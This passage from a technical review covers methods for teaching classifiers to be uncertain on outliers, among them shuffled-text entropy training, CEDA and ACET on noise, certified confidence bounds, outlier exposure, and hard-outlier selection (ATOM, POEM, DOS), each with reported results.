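| Drop | 91 | 95 | 94 | 98 | 83 | 99 | 95 | 98 | 42 |
| Copy one | 55 | 80 | 50 | 11 | 45 | 56 | 16 | 100 | 13 |
| Translate | 25 | 41 | 21 | 37 | 77 | 65 | 59 | 79 | 99 |

Sorting, reversing and shuffling were almost interchangeable as training examples, since a model trained on any one of them caught nearly all the examples made by the other two. They were much less useful against gradient-guided edits. On average, models trained on the four word-order transformations caught 46% of the gradient-guided examples, while models trained on the gradient-guided edits caught 70% of the word-order examples.

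Most of that advantage comes from Drop and Repeat. Training on Drop worked best overall, with an average of 87.4% caught across the other eight transformations. Shuffle came second with 74.7%, well ahead of Replace at 44.5% and Copy one at 40.9%, so choosing words by the model's gradients is evidently not enough to make a good negative example.

Drop may work well because its examples look more like ordinary text. The remaining words keep their order, so the model cannot rely on jumbled grammar or obvious repetition and has to detect that something is missing. Drop's examples were also hard to catch without training on them. Among models trained on other transformations, only those trained on Translate caught more than a third of them.

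Gupta and colleagues did not train a model on sentences with half their words deleted at random, so Drop's success might come from deletion in general rather than from the gradients. They also did not report how many ordinary inputs each of these models rejected. A model trained on Drop could have scored well partly by rejecting too many short or unusual sentences.

### Maximum entropy on shuffled sentences

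Sinha and colleagues used only shuffling. For each MNLI training example, they shuffled the words in both sentences so that no word kept its original position, and they trained RoBERTa to make high-entropy predictions on the shuffled pairs. Accuracy on ordinary examples rose from 90.5% to 90.8%.

To test the model, Sinha and colleagues made 100 shuffled versions of each example and counted the examples for which the model gave at least one version the correct label. The share of such examples fell from 98.4% to 32.8%. It also fell to about 33% on SNLI and on ANLI, a harder inference dataset, although neither was part of the training data. The model therefore applied what it had learned to new sentences, but these were shuffled in the same way as the training sentences.

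The remaining third is probably close to the best sensible result, though they regard it as room for improvement. A model that picked at random among three labels would almost certainly give the correct one at least once in 100 attempts, so its score would be near 100%. A score of one third suggests that the model gives nearly all shuffled versions of an example the same label, whatever the correct answer is. To score zero, it would have to identify the correct label and then give a different one. The measure counts only labels, so it doesn't show how far the model's confidence fell.

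### Why shuffling worked when random shortening did not

These results seem to conflict with the random control in the input reduction experiment. The most likely explanation has two parts, though none of these researchers tested it directly.

RoBERTa was already wrongly confident on shuffled sentences, so the entropy reward had a large error to correct. Feng and colleagues' models may not have been wrongly confident on randomly shortened text.

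The other part of the explanation is the choice of test. The main experiments by Gupta and colleagues and by Sinha and colleagues used the same kinds of damage for training and testing, whereas the random control was tested only on fragments from input reduction. The transfer table supports this. A model trained on shuffled text caught 99.62% of new shuffled inputs but only 32.87% of those made by Drop, the transformation most like input reduction. Someone who tested it only on Drop might have concluded that shuffling teaches very little.

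The first part has weaker support, because Feng and colleagues did not report the model's confidence on their random fragments. Gupta and colleagues' data cannot resolve this either, because average confidence on MNLI was above 90% for all nine transformations, leaving no low-confidence transformation to compare with the others.

### Scrambled text and current language models

Current language models can often work out what scrambled text means, which makes it less clear that they should be uncertain about it. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) showed that GPT-4 could almost perfectly restore text with scrambled letters. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shuffled all the words in the reasoning that models had written for competition mathematics problems, then asked the same models for the answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 was right 89.67% of the time, against 88.67%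 with the original reasoning. OLMo-3.1's accuracy also hardly changed, but GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 91.33% to 62.21%.

The models in that experiment still had the original question, and the shuffled reasoning usually contained the answer, so they mainly had to find it. But on programming problems, OLMo-3.1's accuracy fell from 55.91% to 0.25% when the reasoning was shuffled. Models also struggle when they must recover an exact order. Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, scrambled fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. None of the twelve models restored more than 32% of the expressions without step-by-step reasoning, and the best result with it was 62%.

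Language models also answer some prompts that make no sense. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) report that a model asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" replied "France". They replaced the words of familiar instructions with random words of the same grammatical type but kept the material the model was meant to work on. Llama-4-Maverick still gave the expected answer 83% of the time on a sentiment task and 60% on an inference task. For OLMo-2-7B, the figures were 15% and 33%. "France" is a fair guess at what someone who mentions Paris might want, but a model that noticed the problem could have asked what the question meant.

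A model can register damage to its input internally and still report high confidence. In *Unsure but Certain*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026) added typing errors to mathematics questions for LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which selects the order in which it fills in the words of its answer. A simple classifier could tell damaged from clean questions almost perfectly from the model's internal activity. Accuracy fell from 56.0% to 37.3%, but average confidence fell only from 0.988 to 0.982. Yadav and colleagues suggest that the model repairs the question into a coherent one, sometimes changing what the user meant, and then answers the repaired version. Training the model to be less confident where the classifier detected damage did not improve how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Two conventional language models, which write one word after another, kept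 more of their ability to separate the two under the same typing errors.

Models are more critical when asked to judge the text itself. Olsen and Padó (2026), in *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, asked two small language models to rate how much sense odd sentences made, and both gave lower ratings than people did. None of these experiments trained a language model to abstain on scrambled text. A developer doing so would first need to check which scrambled prompts can no longer be answered, because training the model to abstain on the rest would teach it to refuse questions it can answer.

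## Random noise and adversarially altered noise in image classifiers

Scrambled text often keeps enough information for an answer, but an image of random noise contains no object to identify, which makes it a cleaner negative example. Hein and colleagues used noise to compare random and mined examples directly. They trained one network to be uncertain about random noise, and another to be uncertain about noise that a search had first altered to make that network confident. They then tested both networks on both kinds of noise. The experiments with input reduction did not include this comparison.

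### How to make the noise

Hein and colleagues made half of the noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images, and half by giving every pixel a random value between 0 and 1. Neighbouring pixels in such images are almost unrelated, unlike those in a photograph. The researchers therefore blurred each image with a Gaussian filter of random width between 1.0 and 2.5, then stretched the pixel values to fill the range from 0 to 1 again, because blurring reduces contrast.

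Their simpler method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), minimises

average of −log p_y(x) over ordinary images + λ × average of log p_max(z) over noise images

where z is a noise image, p_max is the network's confidence and λ is 1. With ten classes, the penalty falls from −0.01 at a confidence of 0.99 to −2.30 at uniform probabilities.

Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) replaces the noise image with the worst image the search can find near it:

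average of −log p_y(x) over ordinary images + λ × average of [maximum of log p_max(u) over images u near z] over noise images

An image u counts as near z if no pixel differs by more than 0.3. Finding the exact maximum confidence among these images is impractical, so Hein and colleagues approximate it by projected gradient ascent. Starting from z, the search calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the confidence, then moves the pixels in steps of 0.0075 in the direction that raises it. If a pixel moves past the 0.3 limit, the search puts it back at the limit. After 40 steps, the network trains on the resulting image.

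A change of 0.3 is nearly a third of the full range from black to white. Yet the altered images still looked like noise and contained nothing resembling the training images, so uncertainty remained the right response. Because each search uses the current network, the negative examples change as the network improves. The drawback is that every batch of noise needs 40 extra rounds of gradient calculation.

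### Results on random and altered noise

The main results come from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives each network's mean confidence and, in brackets, the AUROC for separating the test images from ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Random noise | 0.825 (0.827) | 0.100 (1.000) | 0.100 (1.000) |
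| Altered noise | 1.000 (0.035) | 0.985 (0.032) | 0.112 (0.999) |
| House numbers | 0.800 (0.850) | 0.327 (0.978) | 0.263 (0.981) |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 (0.856) | 0.761 (0.850) | 0.764 (0.852) |
| Classrooms | 0.738 (0.872) | 0.735 (0.864) | 0.745 (0.858) |

Both methods reduced confidence on random noise to 0.100, the lowest possible value with ten classes. But when the search altered the noise, the CEDA network's confidence rose to 0.985, while the ACET network's rose only to 0.112. CEDA's AUROC of 0.032 means it was nearly always more confident about altered noise than about a real photograph. Neither method reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the error rate was 8.87% with ordinary training, 8.87% with CEDA and 8.44% with ACET.

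The test on altered noise favours ACET because it uses the same kind of search as ACET's training, with 200 steps instead of 40. The test on random noise likewise favours CEDA, but ACET, which trains on mined noise, did equally well on it. In this experiment, CEDA's training on random noise gave almost no protection against the search.

Hein and colleagues suggest that random sampling might need too many examples to lower confidence everywhere. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and a network can be uncertain at every sampled point while remaining confident at points nearby. Results on MNIST (handwritten digits) fit this explanation. Its images have only 784 pixel values, and the CEDA network already resisted altered noise, with a mean confidence of 0.102. ACET was slightly worse at 0.162. On SVHN (house numbers), whose images have as many pixel values as CIFAR-10's, mean confidence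 was 0.946 for CEDA and 0.101 for ACET. Handwritten digits are also simpler than photographs, so image size may not be the only reason.

### Results on real images

A detector that works only on noise would have little practical use. When the network was trained on SVHN, both methods also lowered its confidence on real outliers, and ACET lowered it more. Mean confidence on photographs of classrooms was 0.722 with ordinary training, 0.364 with CEDA and 0.148 with ACET. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the corresponding figures were 0.732, 0.551 and 0.435.

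The CIFAR-10 network improved on house numbers but hardly at all on other photographs. Mean confidence on CIFAR-100, which contains similar small pictures of different objects, was 0.764 with ordinary training, 0.761 with CEDA and 0.764 with ACET. Training on noise seems to help a network reject far outliers, but not unfamiliar objects in photographs that resemble its training images. The MNIST network had a milder version of this problem with handwritten letters, where confidence fell only from 0.821 to 0.752 with ACET. Some of that confidence is reasonable, because a handwritten "o" can look exactly like a zero.

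The problem is mainly the noise, since the same penalty works better on other negative examples. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, applied CEDA to a large collection of real photographs, as in outlier exposure. This raised the network's AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 from 0.843 with ordinary training to 0.918.

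### Why scaling up an input makes a network confident

Training on noise also cannot make an ordinary ReLU network uncertain everywhere, because multiplying almost any input by a large enough number drives the network's confidence towards 1. The main condition of the theorem behind this result is that no two classes have scores that change identically with the input in any region, which is very likely to hold for a trained network.

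The proof begins with the ReLU unit, which outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise leaves the input unchanged. Once we fix which units output zero, the rest of the network is linear, and its scores are Vx + a for some matrix V and vector a. A network has a finite number of units, so it divides the input space into a finite number of regions, each with its own V and a.

These regions are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it. If one follows the line αx outwards from the origin, it can therefore never leave a region and come back. After a finite number of crossings it must enter a region that it never leaves. In that last region, the score of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is row k of V. Let k be the class with the largest v_k · x. Its probability is

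p_k(αx) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp[α(v_l − v_k) · x + a_l − a_k])

where the sum covers every other class l. Each (v_l − v_k) · x is negative, so every term in the sum shrinks to zero as α grows, and the probability approaches 1. The theorem covers "almost any" input because two classes can tie for the largest value, but only on a negligible set of inputs.

Suppose v · x is 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for three classes, and the constants a are zero. The confidence is 0.37 for the original input, 0.67 for one ten times as large and above 0.9999 for one a hundred times as large. It rises because the gaps between the scores grow in proportion to the input, even though the larger inputs give the network no new evidence.

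*Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that people often overstate how widely this result applies, since it is specific to ReLU networks. The original proof also covers leaky ReLU, a variant that shrinks negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. Hein and colleagues show that a radial basis function network, an older design that scores an input by its distance from stored examples, behaves in the opposite way. Far from the examples, all its scores shrink towards zero, so its probabilities become equal.

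The theorem does not guarantee overconfidence on valid images, because their pixel values cannot exceed 1, but a network can still be overconfident on them. To reach 99.9% confidence on random images, Hein and colleagues typically had to multiply the pixel values by 8.1 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and by 45.3 for the ACET network, which made the images invalid. When they clipped the values to the permitted range, the ordinary network was still over 95% confident on 99.9% of the images, and the ACET network on 3.4%. On SVHN, the ACET network was still that confident on 50.2%.

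Some inputs have no such limits. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the theorem to cases where only part of the input grows, such as the time for which a model predicts a patient's disease score. In its experiments, predictions reached their limiting behaviour only a few years beyond the available data.

A change of architecture can remove the problem. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, added two simple density models, one estimating how common an input is among ordinary images and the other how common it is among outliers. The combined prediction is

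p(y | x) = [p_net(y | x) × d_in(x) + (1/K) × d_out(x)] / [d_in(x) + d_out(x)]

where d_in and d_out are the two densities and K is the number of classes. Both models are mixtures of Gaussians, and Meinke and Hein keep the outlier Gaussians wider, so that they fade more slowly with distance. Far from the data, d_out dominates and the prediction approaches 1/K for every class.

This guarantee is much less useful close to the data. When Bitterwolf and colleagues changed each pixel of CIFAR-100 photographs by at most 0.01, the method's AUROC fell from 0.930 to 0.233.

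### Confidence that fades as an image changes

Although ACET starts from noise, it also lowered confidence on adversarial examples made from real images. On SVHN, mean confidence on them fell from 1.000 to 0.369 and the AUROC rose from 0.004 to 0.778, though on CIFAR-10 the AUROC was still only 0.512. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, made this the purpose of the training. Standard adversarial training keeps the original label on an altered image. Stutz and colleagues instead move the target gradually from that label towards uniform probabilities:

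target = w × (all probability on the correct class) + (1 − w) × (1/K for each class)

w = (1 − min(1, d/ε))^10

Here d is the largest change to any pixel and ε is the limit on changes during training, 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. With ten classes, the target for the correct class is 1 when the image is unaltered. It falls to 0.41 when d is one tenth of ε, and to 0.101 when d is half of ε, close to the 0.1 of a uniform distribution. During training, half of each batch is unaltered, and a search alters the other half to raise the network's confidence in a wrong class.

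An altered image of a cat still shows a cat, so it is not strictly a negative example. To avoid being fooled, the network gives up answers that a person could defend. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) objects to treating altered ordinary images as outliers because doing so causes false alarms. Its method trains the detector to work when an attacker alters either ordinary images or outliers.

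The argument for low confidence is that it extends more sensibly to unfamiliar inputs. Training a network to keep the same answer within a distance ε of an input doesn't determine its output beyond that distance, where uniform probabilities are at least a reasonable default. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) adds that rejecting inputs by confidence can withstand an informed attacker only if confidence is low throughout the region around ordinary images.

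Stutz and colleagues tested this with attacks not used in training. They set the confidence threshold to accept 99% of correctly classified, unaltered images, then measured the error rate on the altered images that passed it. They compared their method with adversarial training on an equal mix of unaltered and altered images.

| Attack | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, fading confidence | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, fading confidence |
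|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel changed by up to 0.03, as in training | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| Each pixel changed by up to 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Limit on the Euclidean size of the change | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| Limit on the sum of absolute changes | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| A few pixels changed freely | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |
| Altered random noise (share accepted) | 86.3% | 0.0% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

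The biggest gains were on types of attack not used in training. But when attacks were allowed to change images twice as much, the error rate on CIFAR-10 was still 92.4%. Fading confidence also reduced accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images less than adversarial training did. With no inputs rejected, the error rate on these images was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for adversarial training and 8.3% for ordinary training.

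The result on altered noise is notable because the network had never trained on any noise. But it is weaker evidence than ACET's, because the search could change each pixel by only 0.03, a tenth of what Hein and colleagues allowed. Two existing detectors of adversarial examples also did well on this CIFAR-10 test, accepting 0.1% and 2.4% of the altered noise.

### Stronger searches

All these figures depend on how thoroughly the tester searches. On SVHN, the best single attack on the network of Stutz and colleagues produced an error rate of 23.6%, but taking the worst result for each image across 84 runs raised it to 39.1%. Training for low confidence makes such searches harder because it flattens the confidence around the training examples. Where the confidence is flat, the gradient is zero and gives the search no direction, even if an input a little further away would get a confident answer.

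In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) combined several searches to get around this. Some started from noisy or low-contrast versions of the image, and one used no gradients. They retrained ACET for CIFAR-10 with photographs as the negative examples and let the searches change each pixel by at most 0.01. The AUROC fell to 0.040 on CIFAR-100 photographs, and from 0.999 to 0.402 on smoothed noise.

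Another group's ACET network for CIFAR-10 did much better, scoring 0.805 on the photographs and 0.983 on the noise. But the same group's network for CIFAR-100 scored only 0.003 on noise. Meinke and colleagues conclude that the training gives inconsistent results and sometimes almost no protection.

These networks were trained on altered photographs, so their failures do not directly contradict the original results with noise. In Meinke and Hein's earlier work, a version of ACET also withstood a 500-step search with 50 restarts around random noise, reaching an AUROC of 0.999 on CIFAR-10. But the original experiment used only one kind of search, so its figure of 0.112 is best read as a lower bound on how confident an attacker could make the network.

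### Guaranteed low confidence

Bitterwolf and colleagues avoid this uncertainty by calculating an upper limit on the confidence any search could find. Their method, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of values each pixel may take and works out the range of every unit, layer by layer. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its value must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The ranges can be wider than necessary because the calculation ignores that a and b may depend on the same pixels.

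At the last layer, this gives a limit D on how far any class's score can exceed another's. With K classes, the confidence then cannot exceed 1/[1 + (K − 1)e^(−D)], which is 0.23 for ten classes and D = 1. On negative examples, training minimises log(D²/2 + 1). The logarithm keeps this term from overwhelming the loss on ordinary images early in training, when D is very large.

For CIFAR-10, Bitterwolf and colleagues used real photographs as negative examples and allowed pixel changes of up to 0.01. The table shows how well each network separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

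| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, after search | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 0.843 | 0.130 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0 |
| CEDA | 88.6% | 0.918 | 0.319 | 0 |
| ACET | 89.3% | 0.907 | 0.745 | 0 |
| Bounds on 80% of negative examples | 90.1% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| Bounds on all negative examples | 90.1% | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

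The guarantee did not reduce accuracy, but it made the detector worse on unaltered images. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute this to the photograph collection, which still contained some objects from the CIFAR-10 classes. To be uncertain about everything near those photographs, a network must also lose confidence on ordinary images. Applying the bounds only to the 80% of photographs that were easiest to bound reduced the loss in detection. The method worked far better on SVHN, because house numbers are easy to tell from the photographs. Its guaranteed AUROC against CIFAR-10 was 0.981 there, with an accuracy of 96.3%.

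Meinke and colleagues reduced the cost by certifying a small separate detector, which estimates the probability q(x) that an image is ordinary. The system's prediction is

p(y | x) = p_net(y | x) × q(x) + (1/K) × (1 − q(x))

The system's confidence cannot exceed 1/K + (1 − 1/K)q(x), however confident the main network becomes. Only q needs a guarantee, so the main network can have any architecture. Meinke and colleagues also forced the detector's final weights to be negative. Under a condition that held in every case they checked, this makes q fall to zero as one scales up an input, which removes the overconfidence that the ReLU theorem predicts.

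Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.99%, about the same as with outlier exposure, and the AUROC against unaltered CIFAR-100 photographs was 0.898. But the guaranteed AUROC was 0.461, slightly worse than chance. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, the classifier accepted 99.7% of the CIFAR-100 photographs altered by the adversarial search. A working system using that threshold would therefore have almost no protection against a determined attacker.

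### Using small changes as a test

Some later methods detect outliers by how a network responds to small changes in its input. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) alters each image slightly at test time and measures how the network's confidence shifts. In an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, confidence shifted more on outliers than on ordinary images, probably because adversarial training stabilises predictions only around ordinary images.

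An attacker who knows about such a test can optimise against it. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) scored how stable a network's decision was under small changes. When the attack did not target this score, the score detected altered images better than confidence did in all 42 runs. Confidence did worse than chance because the attack raised it. When the attack was also optimised to make the decision stable, the score's AUROC fell as low as 0.05, but the attack changed the network's answer less often.

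## Training on real outliers and selecting the hardest ones

After Hein and colleagues trained networks on noise, the networks rejected noise but were almost as confident as before about photographs of unfamiliar objects. Hendrycks and colleagues instead trained on real photographs and text. Their method, outlier exposure, fine-tunes a classifier to assign equal probability to every class on a large, varied collection of data from outside its training distribution.

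Outlier exposure worked well with outliers picked at random. Later researchers tried to improve on it by searching the collection for outliers that the current model mistakes for ordinary data. These are mined negatives, like the fragments from input reduction, but the search usually picks existing examples without altering them.

### A large collection of unrelated data

Hendrycks and colleagues took a classifier that had been trained in the normal way and trained a copy of it further on ordinary examples mixed with outliers. This extra training lasted ten passes for most image networks and two for text classifiers. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or house numbers, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. For text classifiers, they were sentences from Wikipedia articles.

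Hendrycks and colleagues kept the training outliers apart from the test outliers. They removed all images in the CIFAR datasets from the web collection, and they tested on several other kinds of outlier without adjusting any settings to suit them. The table shows the share of ordinary inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of image outliers or 90% of text outliers.

| Ordinary data | Before outlier exposure | After |
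|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet (objects in 200 classes) | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5% | 28.2% |
| Newsgroup posts, by topic | 42.4% | 4.9% |
| Questions, by type | 43.5% | 0.8% |
| Film reviews, by sentiment | 74.9% | 27.3% |

False alarms fell in every case, though the CIFAR-100 network still flagged more than a third of ordinary images. The training outliers did not have to resemble the test outliers. The house-number network's training outliers were photographs of natural scenes, yet its false alarm rate when tested on icons such as emojis fell from 11.4% to 0.3%.

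Hendrycks and colleagues also applied the method to language models that detect unfamiliar text. They trained a model to predict the next word in newspaper articles, then fine-tuned it towards giving every word equal probability on Wikipedia text. The detector flags a passage when the model assigns its words low probability. With the threshold set to catch 90% of outliers, the false-alarm rate fell from 48.5% to 0.98%.

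### Noise, generated images and real photographs

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried training with outliers made by adding noise to ordinary images. The network quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other kinds of outliers. They give no figures for this test, but the result agrees with the CIFAR-10 results of Hein and colleagues.

Generated images are a more ambitious substitute. Kimin Lee and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier alongside a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network, the generator, produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. They steered the generator towards images near the classifier's decision boundary and trained the classifier to have low confidence on them. Hendrycks and colleagues ran this method with its published code, then fine-tuned the resulting classifier on real outliers.

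| Training | CIFAR-10, false alarms | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, false alarms | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.3% | 0.881 | 66.6% | 0.672 |
| With generated outliers | 37.3% | 0.896 | 66.2% | 0.693 |
| With generated, then real outliers | 11.8% | 0.972 | 49.0% | 0.779 |

The generated images raised the AUROC slightly but gave more false alarms on CIFAR-10 at this threshold. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the generator, because Hendrycks and colleagues used one default setting for all the test outliers, whereas Lee and colleagues had tuned their system separately for each kind, using samples of it. But a developer who does not know which outliers will turn up could not tune it that way either.

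Real images also have to be varied. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on outliers from a limited number of CIFAR-100 classes and measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which resembles AUROC but depends on how rare the outliers are. The AUPR was 78.5% with ten outlier classes, 85.1% with thirty and 85.3% with fifty, and further classes barely helped.

Each extra class presumably added images too, so this experiment does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Another comparison separates them better. A sample of 50,000 web images worked almost as well as a larger one, but using CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in only ten classes, hardly improved a CIFAR-100 network.

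Hendrycks and colleagues found that detection improved significantly when they processed the outlier text to look more like the ordinary text. Without this step, the network could satisfy the training penalty by using superficial differences between the two, just as it could by memorising a noise pattern, without learning anything useful about unfamiliar content.

### Selecting outliers by difficulty

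Training on an outlier barely changes the network if the network is already uncertain about it. A random sample from a huge collection may consist mostly of such outliers. *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses the current network to select outliers before every pass through the training data.

The network has an extra class for outliers, and the probability of that class serves as the outlier score. Training changes these scores, so before each pass the procedure draws a new random set of 400,000 images from the web collection and scores them all. It sorts them from lowest score to highest, which puts the hardest images, those scored least like outliers, at the top of the list. It then skips a fraction q of the list and trains on the next 100,000 images. With q = 0 it takes the hardest images, and with q = 0.125 it skips the 50,000 hardest.

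The full method, ATOM, also alters half of the outliers in each batch with an adversarial search, much as ACET alters noise. A simpler version, NTOM, leaves all outliers unaltered. The table gives the share of outliers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary images. Hendrycks and colleagues use the opposite convention. In the columns for altered outliers, an attacker has changed each outlier slightly to get it accepted.

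| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, altered | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random outliers, adversarial search | 2.65% | 44.31% | 51.50% | 70.33% |
| Selected outliers, no search (NTOM) | 1.87% | 99.90% | 36.94% | 99.97% |
| Selected outliers, adversarial search (ATOM) | 1.69% | 20.55% | 32.30% | 38.72% |

The first and last rows use the same loss and the same collection, so the difference between them is due to selection. Selection reduced errors on every dataset, most on CIFAR-100. Selection alone gave no protection against an attacker, and neither did ordinary outlier exposure, whose error rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 3.66% to 99.94% under attack.

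ATOM also did better than random selection on corruptions it had not trained on. Chen and colleagues made 75 corrupted versions of each test outlier (15 kinds of corruption at five strengths) and kept the one that looked most ordinary to the detector. On CIFAR-10, the detector accepted 42.28% of these as ordinary with random selection and 25.26% with ATOM. On CIFAR-100, both methods nearly always failed, accepting 99.70% and 93.15% respectively.

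### When the hardest outliers are too hard

Choosing the very hardest images was not always best. Chen and colleagues trained ATOM at five settings of q and measured the share of unaltered outliers it accepted.

| Ordinary data | q = 0 (hardest) | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 (easiest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.07% | 1.30% | 1.36% | 2.11% | 2.91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.24% | 1.69% | 2.34% | 4.03% | 5.35% |
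| CIFAR-100 | 44.38% | 26.91% | 32.43% | 32.30% | 38.56% |

The hardest outliers were clearly best for house numbers, but for CIFAR-100 they were worse than even the easiest ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to near-duplicates of CIFAR images in the outlier collection. If the collection includes a web picture of a cat, which the network correctly treats as ordinary, training the network to reject it is a mistake. The web images contain no near-duplicates of the house numbers. When Chen and colleagues switched to a reduced-size version of ImageNet, which has far fewer near-duplicates, q = 0 became the best setting for every dataset. The share of outliers accepted on CIFAR-100 also fell from 32.30% to 15.49%, nearly as large a gain as selection had achieved within the first collection.

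On CIFAR-100, training on the easiest quarter of the candidates gave an error rate of 38.56%, compared with 51.50% for random selection. Near-duplicates may explain this, because a random sample includes them and the easiest quarter leaves them out. If only difficulty mattered, random selection should have had a lower error rate, since it includes some hard examples. It did on CIFAR-10, with 2.65% compared with 5.35% for the easiest quarter.

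The best value of q is hard to know in advance. Chen and colleagues used a separate set of web images to choose q = 0.5 for CIFAR-100, although 0.125 did better on the test outliers. Some researchers now treat it as normal for an outlier collection to contain some ordinary examples. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a benchmark with an unlabelled collection of this kind, where a method must separate these examples from the outliers before it can learn from either.

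### Posterior sampling

NTOM relies on one estimate of which outliers are hard, and that estimate may be poor early in training. *POEM* (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022) instead keeps a range of plausible estimates and draws a new one before each pass. This technique, Thompson sampling, comes from the study of repeated choices between options known to be good and options not yet tried.

POEM ranks outliers by a boundary score:

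boundary score of x = −|w · φ(x)|

Here φ(x) is the list of numbers that the network's last hidden layer computes for image x, and w is a list of weights that makes the weighted sum of those numbers positive for outliers and negative for ordinary images. An image with a sum of zero lies exactly on the boundary. An outlier with a sum of 0.2 scores −0.2 and an obvious one with a sum of 3 scores −3, so POEM ranks the first higher.

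POEM uses Bayesian linear regression, a standard method, to estimate a probability distribution over possible weights instead of a single best w. At the start of each pass, it draws one w from this distribution, scores 400,000 candidates with it, and trains on the 50,000 with the highest scores. It then updates the distribution. Different draws place the boundary differently where there is little evidence, so POEM keeps selecting candidates from parts of the collection that a single estimate would neglect.

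On CIFAR-100, POEM accepted 15.14% of outliers at the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images. Random selection with the same loss gave 19.25%, and NTOM, which uses a different loss, gave 19.96%. Ming and colleagues also tripled the number of random outliers, which lowered the rate only to 19.19% and raised training time from 5.0 to 8.9 hours. POEM took 10.3 hours.

The loss in these experiments is another variant of the shared objective, based on the energy of an input, −log Σ exp(z_k), where z_k are the network's raw scores for the classes. Training lowers the energy of ordinary images and raises that of outliers. Unlike softmax confidence, energy changes when all the scores fall by the same amount, so it can reflect weak evidence for every class.

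### Selecting for variety as well as difficulty

The hardest outliers may also be too similar. In *DOS*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) sorted 300,000 web images into six clusters and found that greedy selection, which takes the outliers the network is most confident about, drew almost twice as many images from one cluster as from another. In a separate test, they trained one network on outliers from a single cluster and another on the same number spread evenly across all six. The second network detected new outliers much better.

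For each batch, diverse outlier sampling (DOS) clusters a group of candidates by their features inside the network and keeps only the hardest outlier from each cluster. With a batch size of 64, it forms 64 clusters and so selects 64 hard outliers from different regions of feature space. DOS scales every feature vector to the same length before clustering, because images with large feature values would otherwise influence the clusters too much.

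Jiang and colleagues then kept the collection and the loss fixed and changed only the selection rule. The first three columns use an extra outlier class, and the last uses the energy loss. Each figure is the average share of outliers accepted.

| Selection | CIFAR-100, 300,000 web images | CIFAR-100, small ImageNet images | Ten ImageNet classes, 990 others as outliers | CIFAR-100, 300,000 web images, energy loss |
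|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.9% | 7.6% | 28.5% | 37.7% |
| Greedy (NTOM) | 50.2% | 8.0% | 52.6% | 84.7% |
| Posterior sampling (POEM) | – | – | – | 55.7% |
| Hardest in each cluster (DOS) | 24.4% | 3.2% | 20.7% | 29.4% |

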